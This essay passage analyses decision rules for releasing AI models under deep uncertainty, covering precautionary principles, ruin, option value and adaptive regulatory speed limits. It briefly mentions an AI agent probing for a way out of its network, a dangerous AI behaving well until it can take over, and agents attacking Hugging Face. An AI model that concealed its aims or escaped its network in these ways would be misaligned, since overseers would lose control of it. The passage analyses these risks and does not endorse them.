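All these rules assume that the planner has listed everything that could happen. Under deep uncertainty the list may be incomplete, as it was for the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb, who left a reaction out of their calculations.

Dominitz and Manski add a "residual state", meaning anything that nobody has described, to the list of possible states. They also give each state a number from 0 to 1 for how far it belongs on the list, instead of classing it as either possible or impossible. These numbers aren't probabilities and don't have to add up to 1, so a planner can take one possibility more seriously without taking the others less seriously.

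Economists have run into the need for a residual state. In a 2005 paper, Cogley and Sargent represented US central bankers from 1960 onwards as choosing policies in light of three economic models. Researchers had not yet developed two of the models in 1959, so Cogley and Sargent gave each of those two a starting probability of 1%. Dominitz and Manski say it would have been more appropriate to treat those two models as part of the residual state, since nobody at the time could have described them.

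To use minimax regret with these weights, a planner multiplies each regret by the weight of the state in which it occurs, then finds the largest result for each plan. This doesn't work for maximin, because an impossible state has a weight of 0, which turns all its payoffs into 0. If every plan has a positive payoff in every possible state, 0 is then the worst result for every plan, and all the plans tie.

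Nobody knows the payoffs in the residual state, but a planner may be willing to set limits on them. Suppose the developer has ruled out an immediate release and must choose between staging and halting. The largest regret in the listed states is then 60 for staging and 80 for halting. The developer believes that if something unlisted happens, staging could be up to 1000 worse than halting but never better. If the residual state has a weight of 0.05, staging's weighted regret there is at most 50, and staging remains the better choice. If the weight is 0.1, that regret could be 100, which is more than halting's 80, so the developer should halt.

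Dominitz and Manski interpret the precautionary principle in this way. They draw on Grant and Quiggin's argument that if most surprises are unpleasant, analyzing only known risks will underestimate the cost of options that depend heavily on unknown factors. For example, Dominitz and Manski suggest that earlier studies of climate policy, including Manski's own, may have been too optimistic because they assumed that one of six existing climate models was correct.

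The argument works only if one option is clearly safer against surprises. In the example, the developer assumed that halting could never turn out worse than staging in the residual state. If halting could be up to 1000 worse, a weight of 0.1 would give both plans a weighted regret of 100, and unknown possibilities would no longer be a reason for caution. Dominitz and Manski admit that a planner may find it hard to put a number on the residual state, and they plan to study whether real decision makers find such numbers useful.

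### Starting with the plan

Robust decision making starts with a possible plan, whereas planners usually agree on a forecast first and then look for the plan that suits it best. Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed the method at the research organisation RAND and set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They use a computer to see how the plan would do in a very large number of futures, change it to deal with those in which it does badly, and test it again. The aim is a plan that does acceptably across a wide range of futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

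In a small version of the release example, suppose a dangerous model causes a loss of 60 during a staged release if the developer notices the problem early, but 600 if late. The developer considers a plan acceptable if its regret never exceeds 80.

| Plan | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous and noticed early | Regret if dangerous and noticed late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 1000 | 1000 |
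| Staged release | 20 | 60 | 600 |
| Staged release with an automatic cut-off | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Halt | 100 | 0 | 0 |

None of the three original plans is acceptable in every future. Testing shows that the staged release fails when the developer notices a problem late, so the developer adds a cut-off that stops the model automatically unless staff renew its permissions. The cut-off makes the plan slightly worse in the first two futures but much better in the third, and its regret is now below 80 in every future.

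Someone who thinks the model is almost certainly safe could accept this plan, because they would lose at most 30, and so could someone who thinks the model is probably dangerous. They don't have to agree on the probability first, which is the method's main advantage when nobody can settle what the probability is.

Robust decision making still depends on judgement. Analysts choose which futures to test and how much regret is acceptable, and they can't test a future that nobody has thought of. The share of tested futures in which a plan does well also isn't its probability of success. If a plan passes in 999 out of 1,000 futures and ends in an irrecoverable failure in the other one, the planner has to decide whether to take that future seriously, which again requires judging how likely it is. In such cases the method is most useful for finding the weakness, so that the planner can try to remove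 it before having to make that judgement.

### Weak and strong precaution

Governments are more familiar with the precautionary principle than with any of these rules, but it is vaguer. The 1992 Rio Declaration, from a United Nations conference on the environment, contains a well-known version. Under this version, governments facing a risk of serious or permanent damage may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective protection of the environment.

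This is a weak version because it rules out one excuse for doing nothing but doesn't require any particular action. Under a similar rule for AI, a regulator couldn't reject staged releases just because nobody had proved that a model was dangerous, but could still reject them as too expensive.

About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference in 1998. They said that people *should* take precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if the science isn't settled, and that those who want to carry out the activity should have to show it is safe. For AI, a developer would have to provide evidence of safety before a release. It is hard to see what evidence would be enough, because tests that find no failures can't rule out tiny risks.

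The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more exact version in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He would use maximin only when four conditions hold, which he based on the work of the political philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimate of them would be extremely unreliable.
- The decision makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
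- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner uses insurance as an everyday example. A homeowner pays a small sum that they won't miss much to avoid an unacceptable loss.

In the release example, Gardiner's conditions may well justify rejecting an immediate release, which could end in disaster. But unlike plain maximin, they don't justify halting instead of staging if people can accept a loss of 60, because staging would then have no unacceptable outcome. They would support halting only if a dangerous model could also cause an irrecoverable failure during a staged release, and if people cared little about the benefits they were giving up. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets this last condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. Some people would say this of human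 extinction, while others would still count the lives that a better model might save.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution requires almost no sacrifice and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, nearly every rule recommends it, so the case doesn't show which rule to follow when a precaution requires a large sacrifice or might fail. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also questions whether Gardiner has found what precautionary practices have in common, and argues that a few different practices from navigation match people's intuitions better.

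### Whether precaution forbids everything

In *Precautions & nature*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) counts at least twenty definitions of the precautionary principle. He thinks no reasonable person could object to the weakest ones, but he argues that the strongest ones give no guidance at all, because regulation also creates risks. If people must avoid every step that might cause harm, they are forbidden to act, to regulate and even to do nothing.

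For example, a model that helps criminals find software flaws may also help defenders fix them. A strong precautionary principle would forbid releasing the model, because criminals could use it, and forbid withholding it, because defenders would have to do without it. The principle would also forbid a staged release, which would do some of both kinds of harm.

One reply is that precaution should apply only to threats backed by a certain amount of evidence. Steel points out that this doesn't help when there is also that much evidence that the precaution would cause harm. Another reply, from the philosopher Per Sandin, is that precaution always concerns a particular danger. When a surgeon prescribes antibiotics before an operation, the precaution is against infection, so it doesn't matter for this purpose that heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. Steel rejects this too, because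 anyone deciding how surgeons should use antibiotics ought to consider resistance.

Steel's own answer is proportionality, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the version of the precautionary principle that recommends it doesn't also recommend against it. The efficient choice is the least costly of the consistent precautions. He mentions the 2003 US invasion of Iraq as a possible case for the consistency test. The principle can't justify the war if every version that supports a pre-emptive war also counts against it.

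Suppose a regulator adopts the rule that developers must restrict a model if there is some scientific evidence that releasing it could cause an irrecoverable failure. Halting the release satisfies this rule if halting doesn't create a similar danger. Releasing the model in stages also satisfies it if the developer can contain the damage, and the regulator should then require staging because it costs less. If the damage could spread beyond the first users and become irrecoverable, staging doesn't satisfy the rule, and halting is the only option left.

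This is a good answer to Sunstein because it compares harms of the same kind. Patients might suffer if a useful medical model arrives late, but that doesn't trigger a rule about irrecoverable failure, so the rule doesn't contradict itself. The regulator still weighs their suffering when looking for the precaution with the smallest downsides. However, the regulator had to decide which harms the rule should cover, and people could disagree with that choice. Steel offers some guidance by excluding any version of the rule that lets scientific uncertainty paralyse decisions.

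### The charge of incoherence

Peterson (2006) made a more formal objection in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*. He proved that versions of the principle conflict with conditions he thinks any reasonable decision rule should meet. He had earlier defended the principle with Sandin and other colleagues in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, which answered complaints including that it is ill-defined, absolutist and unscientific.

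The simplest rule Peterson criticizes prefers whichever option is less likely to end in catastrophe and treats options with the same chance of catastrophe as equally good. Suppose two plans both have a 1% chance of catastrophe, but the first has a 90% chance of a large benefit and the second only a 10% chance. The rule treats them as equally good, although the first is obviously better. A defender of the rule can avoid this by using the benefits to break ties.

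Peterson also argues against a principle that is harder to give up. It requires only that people prefer the option with the lower chance of catastrophe when neither chance is negligible, the catastrophes are equally bad, and the difference between the chances is large enough. If a rise from 1% to 2% is large enough, then no benefit can justify the riskier option, not even a cure for every cancer. Peterson thinks a reasonable rule has to allow some trade-offs between benefits and the risk of catastrophe.

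Boyer‐Kassem (2017) replied in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* that Peterson had assumed what he needed to prove. Someone who accepts the principle thinks that ordinary benefits can't be weighed against catastrophes, so they have no reason to accept a condition that requires weighing them. Steel objected that any exact amount of extra benefit chosen to balance a given increase in the chance of catastrophe would be arbitrary.

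Stewart has since shown that the conflict doesn't depend on an exact balance. It arises if there is one pair of options where the riskier one is acceptable even though its chance of catastrophe is high enough, and different enough from the other's, for the principle to apply. It also arises when some values and some likelihoods can't be compared. A defender can avoid the conflict by denying that any such pair exists, but this is a strong claim, and many defenders want to allow some trade-offs.

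*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) considers two ways to allow them. One is for the principle to ignore small differences in the chance of catastrophe. Suppose it ignores differences below half a percentage point, and plans A, B and C have chances of 1%, 1.4% and 1.8%. If each plan brings more benefits than the one before it, the planner prefers B to A and C to B. But the difference between A and C is too large to ignore, so the planner also prefers A to C, which means they will prefer another plan to whichever one they choose.

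Alternatively, the principle could ignore any chance of catastrophe below some threshold. This avoids going round in circles, but many small risks can add up to a large one, as in the earlier example of 44 releases. The planner therefore can't judge policies one at a time, and Stefánsson considers it impossible in practice to evaluate all the policies they will ever adopt at once.

These results don't apply when people can't judge which option is more likely to end in catastrophe, although Stefánsson thinks this almost never happens. They also don't affect versions of the principle that concern how people gather evidence or set up a decision. For AI releases, the problem with thresholds seems most important to me, because developers and regulators judge models one at a time.

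### One release or the whole series

Vredenburgh discusses the same problem in a reply to a paper on "AI survival stories" by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. Cappelen and colleagues begin by assuming that powerful AI systems would destroy humanity and ask what could prevent it. Technical limits might stop anyone from building such systems, societies might ban them, the systems might have aims compatible with human survival, or people might reliably control them. The three philosophers think a ban is more likely to follow an accident than careful reflection.

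Vredenburgh thinks the precautionary principle is unlikely to persuade governments to introduce a ban without an accident, because what it recommends depends on how many decisions they consider together. One slightly more capable model adds very little risk and may bring large benefits, so the principle would probably favour releasing it. But the whole series of releases may carry enough risk for the principle to recommend caution. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will consider the whole series, given their record on climate change.

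She also has a moral objection to relying on accidents. If a regulator kept safety rules loose in the hope that an accident would build support for a ban, they would be using the victims to protect others. The accident would also have to be bad enough to change public opinion without being irrecoverable, and nobody could plan that reliably.

Her point about scope is convincing as a prediction of how governments will behave, but the two scopes aren't equally reasonable when failure would be irrecoverable. A disaster caused by the fifth release would also take away the benefits of every later release, and a planner who looks at one release at a time leaves out this loss.

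### Ruin

*The Precautionary Principle* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't apply to ruin, their word for irrecoverable harm, because people take such risks repeatedly. If the chance of ruin stays the same each time, however small, the chance of survival approaches zero as people keep taking the risk.

A gambler repeatedly stakes everything on a bet with a 99% chance of increasing their wealth by half and a 1% chance of losing it all. Each round multiplies their expected wealth by 1.485, so maximising expected wealth means always playing again. After 300 rounds, there is a 95% chance that they have nothing. The average across many such gamblers is still enormous, but only because of the huge fortunes of the 5% who never lose. That average is of little use to humanity, which is in the position of a single gambler.

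Taleb and colleagues recommend precaution only against harms that could spread through a whole system and become global. They argued that genetically modified crops belong in this category but nuclear power can be managed in the ordinary way, because a nuclear accident mostly harms one region. Their conclusion about crops is controversial, but the distinction also applies to AI. A faulty model in one hospital is a local danger, but a faulty model that copies itself across the internet could cause global harm.

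The ruin argument is weaker if the risk falls over time. If the chance of ruin is 1% in the first year and halves every year, the total chance never reaches 2%. Developers who believe that each generation of AI will make the next one safer can therefore accept the mathematics and still keep building. But they would need evidence that the risk is falling fast enough, and more capable models might increase it.

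Sunstein's objection also applies here. If every option carries some chance of ruin, people can't refuse all such risks. For instance, halting AI development might leave humanity more exposed to a pandemic or an asteroid. The argument then supports choosing the option with the lowest total chance of ruin, which requires estimating that chance for each option.

### Fat tails and infinite losses

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion from the statistics of extreme events. A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of a loss falls slowly as the loss gets larger. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing 10, a 1 in 100 chance of losing 100, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000, and so on without limit. Each adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. If the probability fell a hundredfold at each step instead, the losses would add 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on,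 for a total of about 1.11.

Weitzman's "dismal theorem", in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), shows how limited data can produce such a tail. Suppose future consumption is *e*^*y*, where *y* follows a normal distribution, but people have to estimate its variance from a limited number of observations. Their uncertainty about the variance gives *y* a Student's *t* distribution, which has fatter tails. In a standard economic model, an extra unit of consumption is worth *e*^(−*ηy*), where *η* measures how much more people value extra consumption when they are poor. As *y* falls, this value grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value of an extra unit is infinite. Taken literally, the result implies that people today should give up almost everything to make sure of a little more consumption in the future.

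Weitzman knew that people wouldn't do this, and that limiting how bad a catastrophe can be makes the result finite. He argued that the result then depends on the limit. In the fat-tailed example, the expected loss is 6 if losses above a million are ignored and 12 if only those above a trillion are. Data about ordinary events can't show which limit is right.

William Nordhaus, who created one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He agreed that the choice of distribution is important but argued that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of extra consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He thought the second condition implausible because it implies that people would pay almost anything to avoid even a tiny chance of losing all consumption. In practice, societies spend fairly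 modest sums on such dangers, including asteroids.

Nordhaus is right that the infinite result shouldn't guide policy. But his objection doesn't refute Weitzman's weaker claim that a cost-benefit analysis can depend mostly on assumptions about events nobody has observed. An analyst who reports one expected value for releasing a frontier model should at least show how much that value changes if the worst outcome is ten times as bad.

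### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

If people multiply probabilities by losses without any limit, anyone can change their decision by inventing a large enough loss. Suppose someone claims that releasing a harmless model has a one in a billion chance of causing a loss of a trillion. The expected loss is 1,000, which outweighs the benefit of 100 in the release example. Someone else can then reverse the decision by claiming that *not* releasing the model has the same chance of causing a loss of two trillion.

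Bostrom illustrated this in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades his victim to hand over his wallet by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of receiving it seems worth the money.

A planner could ignore probabilities below some threshold, but, as Stefánsson found, this could mean ignoring many small risks that together are serious. A planner could also limit how bad an outcome can be, but then the decision depends on where the limit is. Gardiner instead requires outcomes to be realistic, which means having a reason to believe the story. The philosopher David Resnik similarly wants reasonable measures against threats that are serious and plausible, and he considers a threat plausible if there are scientific arguments for it. This excludes the mugger's promise, although Resnik accepts that a plausible threat can still be extremely unlikely.

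The case for caution about AI doesn't usually rest on such small numbers. Kokotajlo, for example, would put the chance of failing a single critical try at about a third even if over-optimism were the only problem. With the payoffs used here, a staged release is better than an immediate one even when the chance of danger is only 3%. Someone who believes the chance is one in a billion has good reason to reject that caution, but they disagree with the estimate, and multiplying probabilities by losses would also lead them to release the model.

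## When waiting or going slowly is worth its price

A planner who can't tell whether a model is safe to release may be able to decide next year instead, when people know more. Option value is the value of keeping the choice open until then. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, in work published the same year, developed the idea for decisions about wild land. People who leave a valley alone this year can still flood it for a reservoir next year, but once they flood it, they can't get the valley back or act on anything they later learn about what it was worth.

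Arrow and Fisher showed that planners who ignore this chance undervalue the untouched valley, even if they don't mind risk. Henry called this extra reason to hold back the "irreversibility effect".

### A worked case

Suppose that releasing a model gains 100 with probability 0.8 and loses 300 with probability 0.2, and that nobody can undo the release. The expected gain is 80 − 60, or 20, so a planner who must decide today should release it. If the planner could instead wait one period and learn whether the model is safe, they would release it only if it was, gaining 100 with probability 0.8 and otherwise losing nothing. If a gain one period later counts for 0.9 as much, waiting is worth 0.9 × 80, or 72.

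If the planner learns nothing by waiting, they face the same gamble one period later. The delay reduces its value to 0.9 × 20, or 18, so going ahead at once is better.

The gap between 72 and 18 is the value of the information. The OECD calls this quasi-option value and says it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If the developer could withdraw a dangerous model at a loss of only 10, for example, releasing it now would be worth 80 − 2 = 78, which is more than waiting to learn whether it is dangerous.

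| What happens during the wait | Value of waiting (going ahead now is worth 20) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| Tests have a 50% chance of revealing the danger, if there is one | 45 |
| Engineers halve the chance of danger, but nobody learns whether any remains | 54 |
| The planner learns the truth | 72 |

Delay therefore helps only through what people learn or fix while they wait. In this case, waiting reduces the expected value by only 2, so a 4% chance of discovering the danger is enough to justify it. But if the probability of danger were 5% instead of 20%, going ahead now would be worth 80, and tests would need about a 59% chance of revealing the danger to make waiting worthwhile.

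The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety protocols. By the reasoning above, the pause would have been worth as much as those protocols. OpenAI did fix something during its pause in the autumn of 2026, when it cut off its models' internet access. In Bostrom's model, when to launch a superintelligence also depends on how quickly safety improves during a delay.

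### When expecting to learn is a reason to do more now

Expecting to learn more later is not always a reason to be more cautious today, as Epstein (1980) showed in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*. In his problem, a planner chooses a level of activity *x*, receives some information, and then makes another choice. *J*(*x*, *π*) is the best result the planner can achieve after choosing *x* if they then hold belief *π*. If the increase in *J* from slightly more *x* is a concave function of *π*, better information justifies a lower *x* now, and if it is convex, a higher one. Epstein's condition doesn't give an answer when the function is neither.

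An invented example shows how expected information can justify doing more. In each of two years, a factory can run zero, one or two production lines. The first line earns 10 a year and the second earns 6. The waste builds up in a lake that has a 20% chance of being fragile. If it is fragile, running more than two lines in total over the two years will kill it, at a loss of 150.

An owner who will learn nothing about the lake should run one line each year, which earns 20. Running both lines in both years would earn 32 but carry an expected loss of 30. Now suppose scientists will report on the lake after the first year. Because any warning will come in time, the owner should pollute more in the first year by running both lines, then run both again if the lake is sturdy and neither if it is fragile. This plan is worth 28.8 on average, compared with 24.8 for starting with one line.

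In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a more general version, in which people use something that may cause damage later and science gradually reveals how much. They found that scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's "prudence" is more than twice their "absolute risk aversion". If *u* is the value people get from consumption, absolute risk aversion (−*u*″/*u*′) measures how much they dislike a gamble, and prudence (−*u*‴/*u*″) measures how much more they save when the future becomes riskier.

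In the form of *u* that economists use most, a single number *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At consumption *c*, absolute risk aversion is *γ*/*c* and prudence is (*γ* + 1)/*c*, so the condition holds only if *γ* is below 1. Economists commonly assume that *γ* is 1 or more. *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect* argues that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than people had thought, but agrees that it fails when people are reluctant to shift consumption between periods, which in the standard model means that *γ* is high.

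Gollier and Treich conclude in *Option Value and Precaution* that the irreversibility effect gives precaution only a weak economic basis, because other influences can outweigh it. For example, people who expect to know more later can also expect to respond better, so they have less need to make sacrifices in advance.

These results are less reassuring when an early step could be fatal. In the factory example, the owner could run both lines in the first year and still stop before killing the lake. If a fragile lake could survive only one line in total, running both at once would have an expected value of −1.2, compared with 22.8 for starting with one. Expecting a report is a reason to do more now only if the owner can still act on the report when it arrives.

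### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, calculated how quickly an economy should adopt a technology such as AI if people learn about its dangers simply as time passes. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back, and the damage in those sectors grows with the technology's capabilities.

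In their example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous in this way, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. The hazard rate therefore starts at 0.2 × 0.05, or 1% a year. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident, and by their formula, the chance that a disaster is still to come falls to about 8% after 20 such years and 3% after 40.

A sector should switch when the output it would gain today exceeds the expected loss from being trapped. That loss is the hazard rate, times the chance of being unable to switch back, times the discounted value of all later damage and lost output. The least dangerous sectors should switch first. Adoption should usually start slowly and then speed up, and in the example it takes about 40 years to reach every sector.

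Acemoglu and Lensman also found that if the potential damage is large, a faster-improving technology should eventually spread more slowly. When they raised its growth rate from 2.6% to 3.8% a year, full adoption took almost 60 years. Faster growth makes a disaster worse, and because the benefits lie further in the future, a short delay sacrifices relatively little. If the damage in a sector would be smaller than what the technology produces there, the technology should be adopted faster when it improves faster.

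The exact number of years shouldn't carry much weight. With a discount rate of 4%, permanent damage that grows at 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 times the first year's damage. If the damage grows at 3.8%, the multiple is 500, and at 4% it is infinite. The 60-year figure therefore comes from a case near that point. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution.

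Their most important assumption is that people learn equally fast no matter how little they use the technology. They argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. But they accept that if early use teaches people something, experimenting in a few sectors may be worthwhile.

### Learning by use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that people can discover a harm only by using AI. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering it in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. If a quarter of the economy uses a harmful AI, there is a 25% chance that people notice the harm in that period.

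Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, the damage is 10 if AI is harmful, and the second period counts for 0.9. Without any learning, a planner should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below 10%. Now suppose the probability is 15% and people can reverse the adoption. Full adoption has an expected value of 1 − 1.5, or −0.5, in the first period, but it reveals whether AI is harmful. The planner then continues only if AI is harmless, which adds 0.9 × 0.85, or 0.765. The total is positive, so the planner should accept an expected loss in the first period in order to learn. With these numbers, the same holds for probabilities of harm up to about 17%.

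If people can't reverse adoption, optimistic and pessimistic planners behave more alike when they expect to learn more about the risk. Without that expectation, a planner who put the chance of harm at 8% would adopt AI everywhere, and one who put it at 11% would adopt none. If they expect to learn more, the first should start with about 65% of the economy and the second with about 44%.

| How people learn | Effect on early adoption if they can reverse it | Effect if they can't |
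|---|---|---|
| By use | More adoption | Less for an optimistic planner, more for a moderately pessimistic one |
| By waiting | No change | Less for an optimistic planner, no change for a pessimistic one |

Gans also considers how learning interacts with measures that limit damage, such as better cybersecurity. If people learn by using the technology and can reverse its adoption, this kind of error tolerance can replace some learning. It reduces the reason to adopt quickly, because discovering a harm early matters less when the harm does less damage.

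A small trial is another way to learn by use. Tewari's *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an investor's analysis of how companies adopt AI, finds that a pilot is better than waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify one.

People learn about frontier AI both by testing it and by using it. Gans thinks laboratory tests are least useful when the effects depend on how millions of people react. For example, no test before release could show what happens to education when most students have an AI tutor. Tests can reveal dangerous behaviour before release, but they aren't always safe themselves, as the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three breaches showed.

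Learning by use is a much weaker argument for speed when failure could be irrecoverable. In Gans's model, a harmful AI does its damage in the first period, and people survive into the second, when they can reduce its use or at least stop it spreading further. If the first sign of danger is the irrecoverable failure itself, using AI more widely only brings that failure closer. Wider use can help only if it causes smaller failures first and those failures resemble the irrecoverable one.

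### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model, in which a company learns more as it scales up a technology and as time passes. In each period, the company decides how far to scale up, for instance by making the technology more capable or releasing it to more people. It can scale up further or stay at the same level, but it can never scale back down.

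People may learn things from a month at a high level that they wouldn't learn from a year at a low level, and vice versa. Some facts may take both a long time and a high level to discover, such as a side effect that appears only after long use on a large scale. Later evidence can also change how people interpret what they saw earlier. For example, an AI agent's odd request in March might look harmless until someone finds out in June that the agent was looking for a way out of its network.

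The technology is either good, so more of it is always better, or bad, so more is always worse. The company is more eager to scale up than society would be, because it receives more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. Suppose a step would bring society a gain of 100 with probability 0.7 and a loss of 300 with probability 0.3, for an expected loss of 20. A company that values the gain at 200 and the loss at 150 has an expected gain of 95. The company also knows at least as much as the regulator, and possibly much more.

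The regulator sets the speed limit by working out how quickly it would scale up the technology if it were in control and had only its own information. It then forbids the company to go further than that in any period and charges nothing for staying below the limit.

A small example shows how this limit depends on where the information comes from. Suppose a technology can be used at level 0, 1 or 3 in each of two periods. In each period, a good technology gains 1 per unit of level and a bad one loses 3. The chance that it is bad is 20%, and gains and losses in the second period are multiplied by 0.9.

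| Level in the first period | Value if time alone reveals the truth | Value if only use at level 1 or above reveals it | Value if only use at level 3 reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **2.16** | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1.82 | **1.82** | 0.74 |
| 3 | 1.14 | 1.14 | **1.14** |

If waiting is enough to learn about the technology, the regulator should set the first limit at 0, as Acemoglu and Lensman's reasoning would suggest. If people have to use the technology to learn about it, the first limit should be 1. In both cases the regulator raises the limit to 3 after good news. After bad news the regulator leaves it unchanged, because nobody can reverse scaling that has already happened.

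The last column is the closest to a first critical try. People learn the truth only at the level where they can no longer use it, so going slowly has no value and the regulator has to decide as if it would learn nothing. With these numbers it would allow level 3 immediately, because the gamble has a positive expected value. If the chance of danger were above 25%, it would allow nothing.

### What the two theorems establish

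Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is about a regulator that doesn't know what the company will learn or exactly how biased it is, and so wants the rule that does best in the worst case. They prove that no rule can guarantee society more than the adaptive speed limit does.

The proof has two parts. First, the company might know exactly what the regulator knows. The regulator could then have chosen any path the company chooses, so no rule can guarantee more than direct control would achieve. Second, the speed limit always achieves at least this much. The company can't exceed the limit, and if it goes right up to it, the result is the same as under direct control. If it stays below, it either has private bad news or wants to keep its options open in case bad news arrives. Because the company is too keen to scale up, any reason strong enough to slow it down is an even stronger reason for society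 to want it to slow down, so society does at least as well as it would have done at the limit.

A tax on scaling up doesn't give the same protection as a hard limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo showed this in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), using a simpler model in which people learn only as the technology develops. A company that sees no bad news may grow just optimistic enough to keep scaling up and paying the tax, even when society would want it to stop. A hard limit would stop it however optimistic it had become. The paper proves that the result for society under a tax can be arbitrarily bad. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this is most natural when harms are rare and extreme, because every period without a disaster makes the technology look safer.

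The second theorem is about whether a regulator would keep to its own rule. A rule is time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator can't find another rule for the remaining periods that would do at least as well in every case and better in some. Many promises fail this test. The company may act to change the next rule, or the regulator may have learned that a danger the rule guarded against isn't real. Once the technology has spread, the regulator may lose its reason to carry out the original plan.

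Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, with a finite number of technology levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best guarantee, treating rules as the same if they differ only in payments that don't affect anyone's choices. Suppose a regulator used the same limit but also paid the company for reaching it. Society would still have its guarantee, but a company with mildly bad news might scale up anyway to collect the money. The regulator would then do better by cancelling the payment, so it would have a reason to break its promise. The speed limit without the payment gives the regulator no such reason, and it doesn't require the regulator to commit years ahead to a deadline or a risk ceiling.

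The results also hold when people can fix the danger as well as learn about it. In this version, a bad technology can become good over time, and this is no more likely when the technology is widely used than when it is little used. Suppose researchers have a 5% chance each month of solving the problem while the technology is little used. They then have a 46% chance of solving it within a year. If the technology's spread has reduced the monthly chance to 1%, their chance over a year is only 11%. Slowing down early may therefore achieve more than slowing down by the same amount later.

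### Assumptions that matter for AI

This model has only two possible states of the world, and a bad technology is harmful at every level above zero, so good results on a small scale are evidence about a large one. But an AI system might be useful up to some level of capability and catastrophic above it. A regulator who treated good results below that level as proof that the technology was good would raise the limit past it. In their 2024 paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo say the results of their earlier model extend to more than two states. A regulator could therefore include a state in which the danger begins only at a high level, but would still need a way to detect that state from results below that level.

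The theorems protect society against what the regulator doesn't know about the company, but not against the regulator's own mistakes about the technology. To calculate the limit, the regulator has to know how much it values each outcome, how likely the technology is to be bad, and how its own information will arrive. In the example where people learn from use at level 1 or above, the best first limit is 3 if the chance of danger is below about 15%, 1 if it's between 15% and 39%, and 0 if it's higher. Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 paper cites a survey in which forecasters at the 25th and 75th percentiles differed by a factor of about 100 on extreme risks from AI. Two regulators whose estimates differed that much could both follow the theorem, and one would allow everything while the other banned the technology.

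A regulator must also be able to measure the level it limits. Users are easy to count, but a model may become more dangerous without gaining any, for instance if someone gives it better tools. A limit on one measure might encourage the company to scale up in another way. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to monitor and enforce them.

They think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because people had since learned a great deal from more powerful systems without significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. People survived that attack and learned from it, which fits the argument. But how strongly a clean record supports it depends on whether a dangerous system would have shown warning signs.

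Suppose there is a 20% chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one has a 10% chance each month of causing a minor accident that reveals the problem. After two years without an accident, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2%, and the regulator has good reason to raise the limit. If the monthly chance of an accident is only 1%, two years without one lowers the chance that the technology is dangerous only to about 16%. If a dangerous AI would behave well at every level until it could take over, two years without an accident would leave the chance at 20%. The delay would then be worthwhile only if researchers used it to find other kinds of evidence or to make the system safer.

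## What too much caution costs

A delay also deprives people of benefits they would have had in the meantime. This harm is easy to overlook because the people who suffer it often don't know that a different decision would have helped them. Sunstein's objection that precautions create risks of their own is easiest to assess in fields where researchers have counted the harm, such as nuclear power and medicine.

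### Reactors and drug trials

After the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident in March 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors within about fourteen months. Power companies burned more fossil fuel instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi examined whether the higher prices caused deaths by leading people to heat their homes less.

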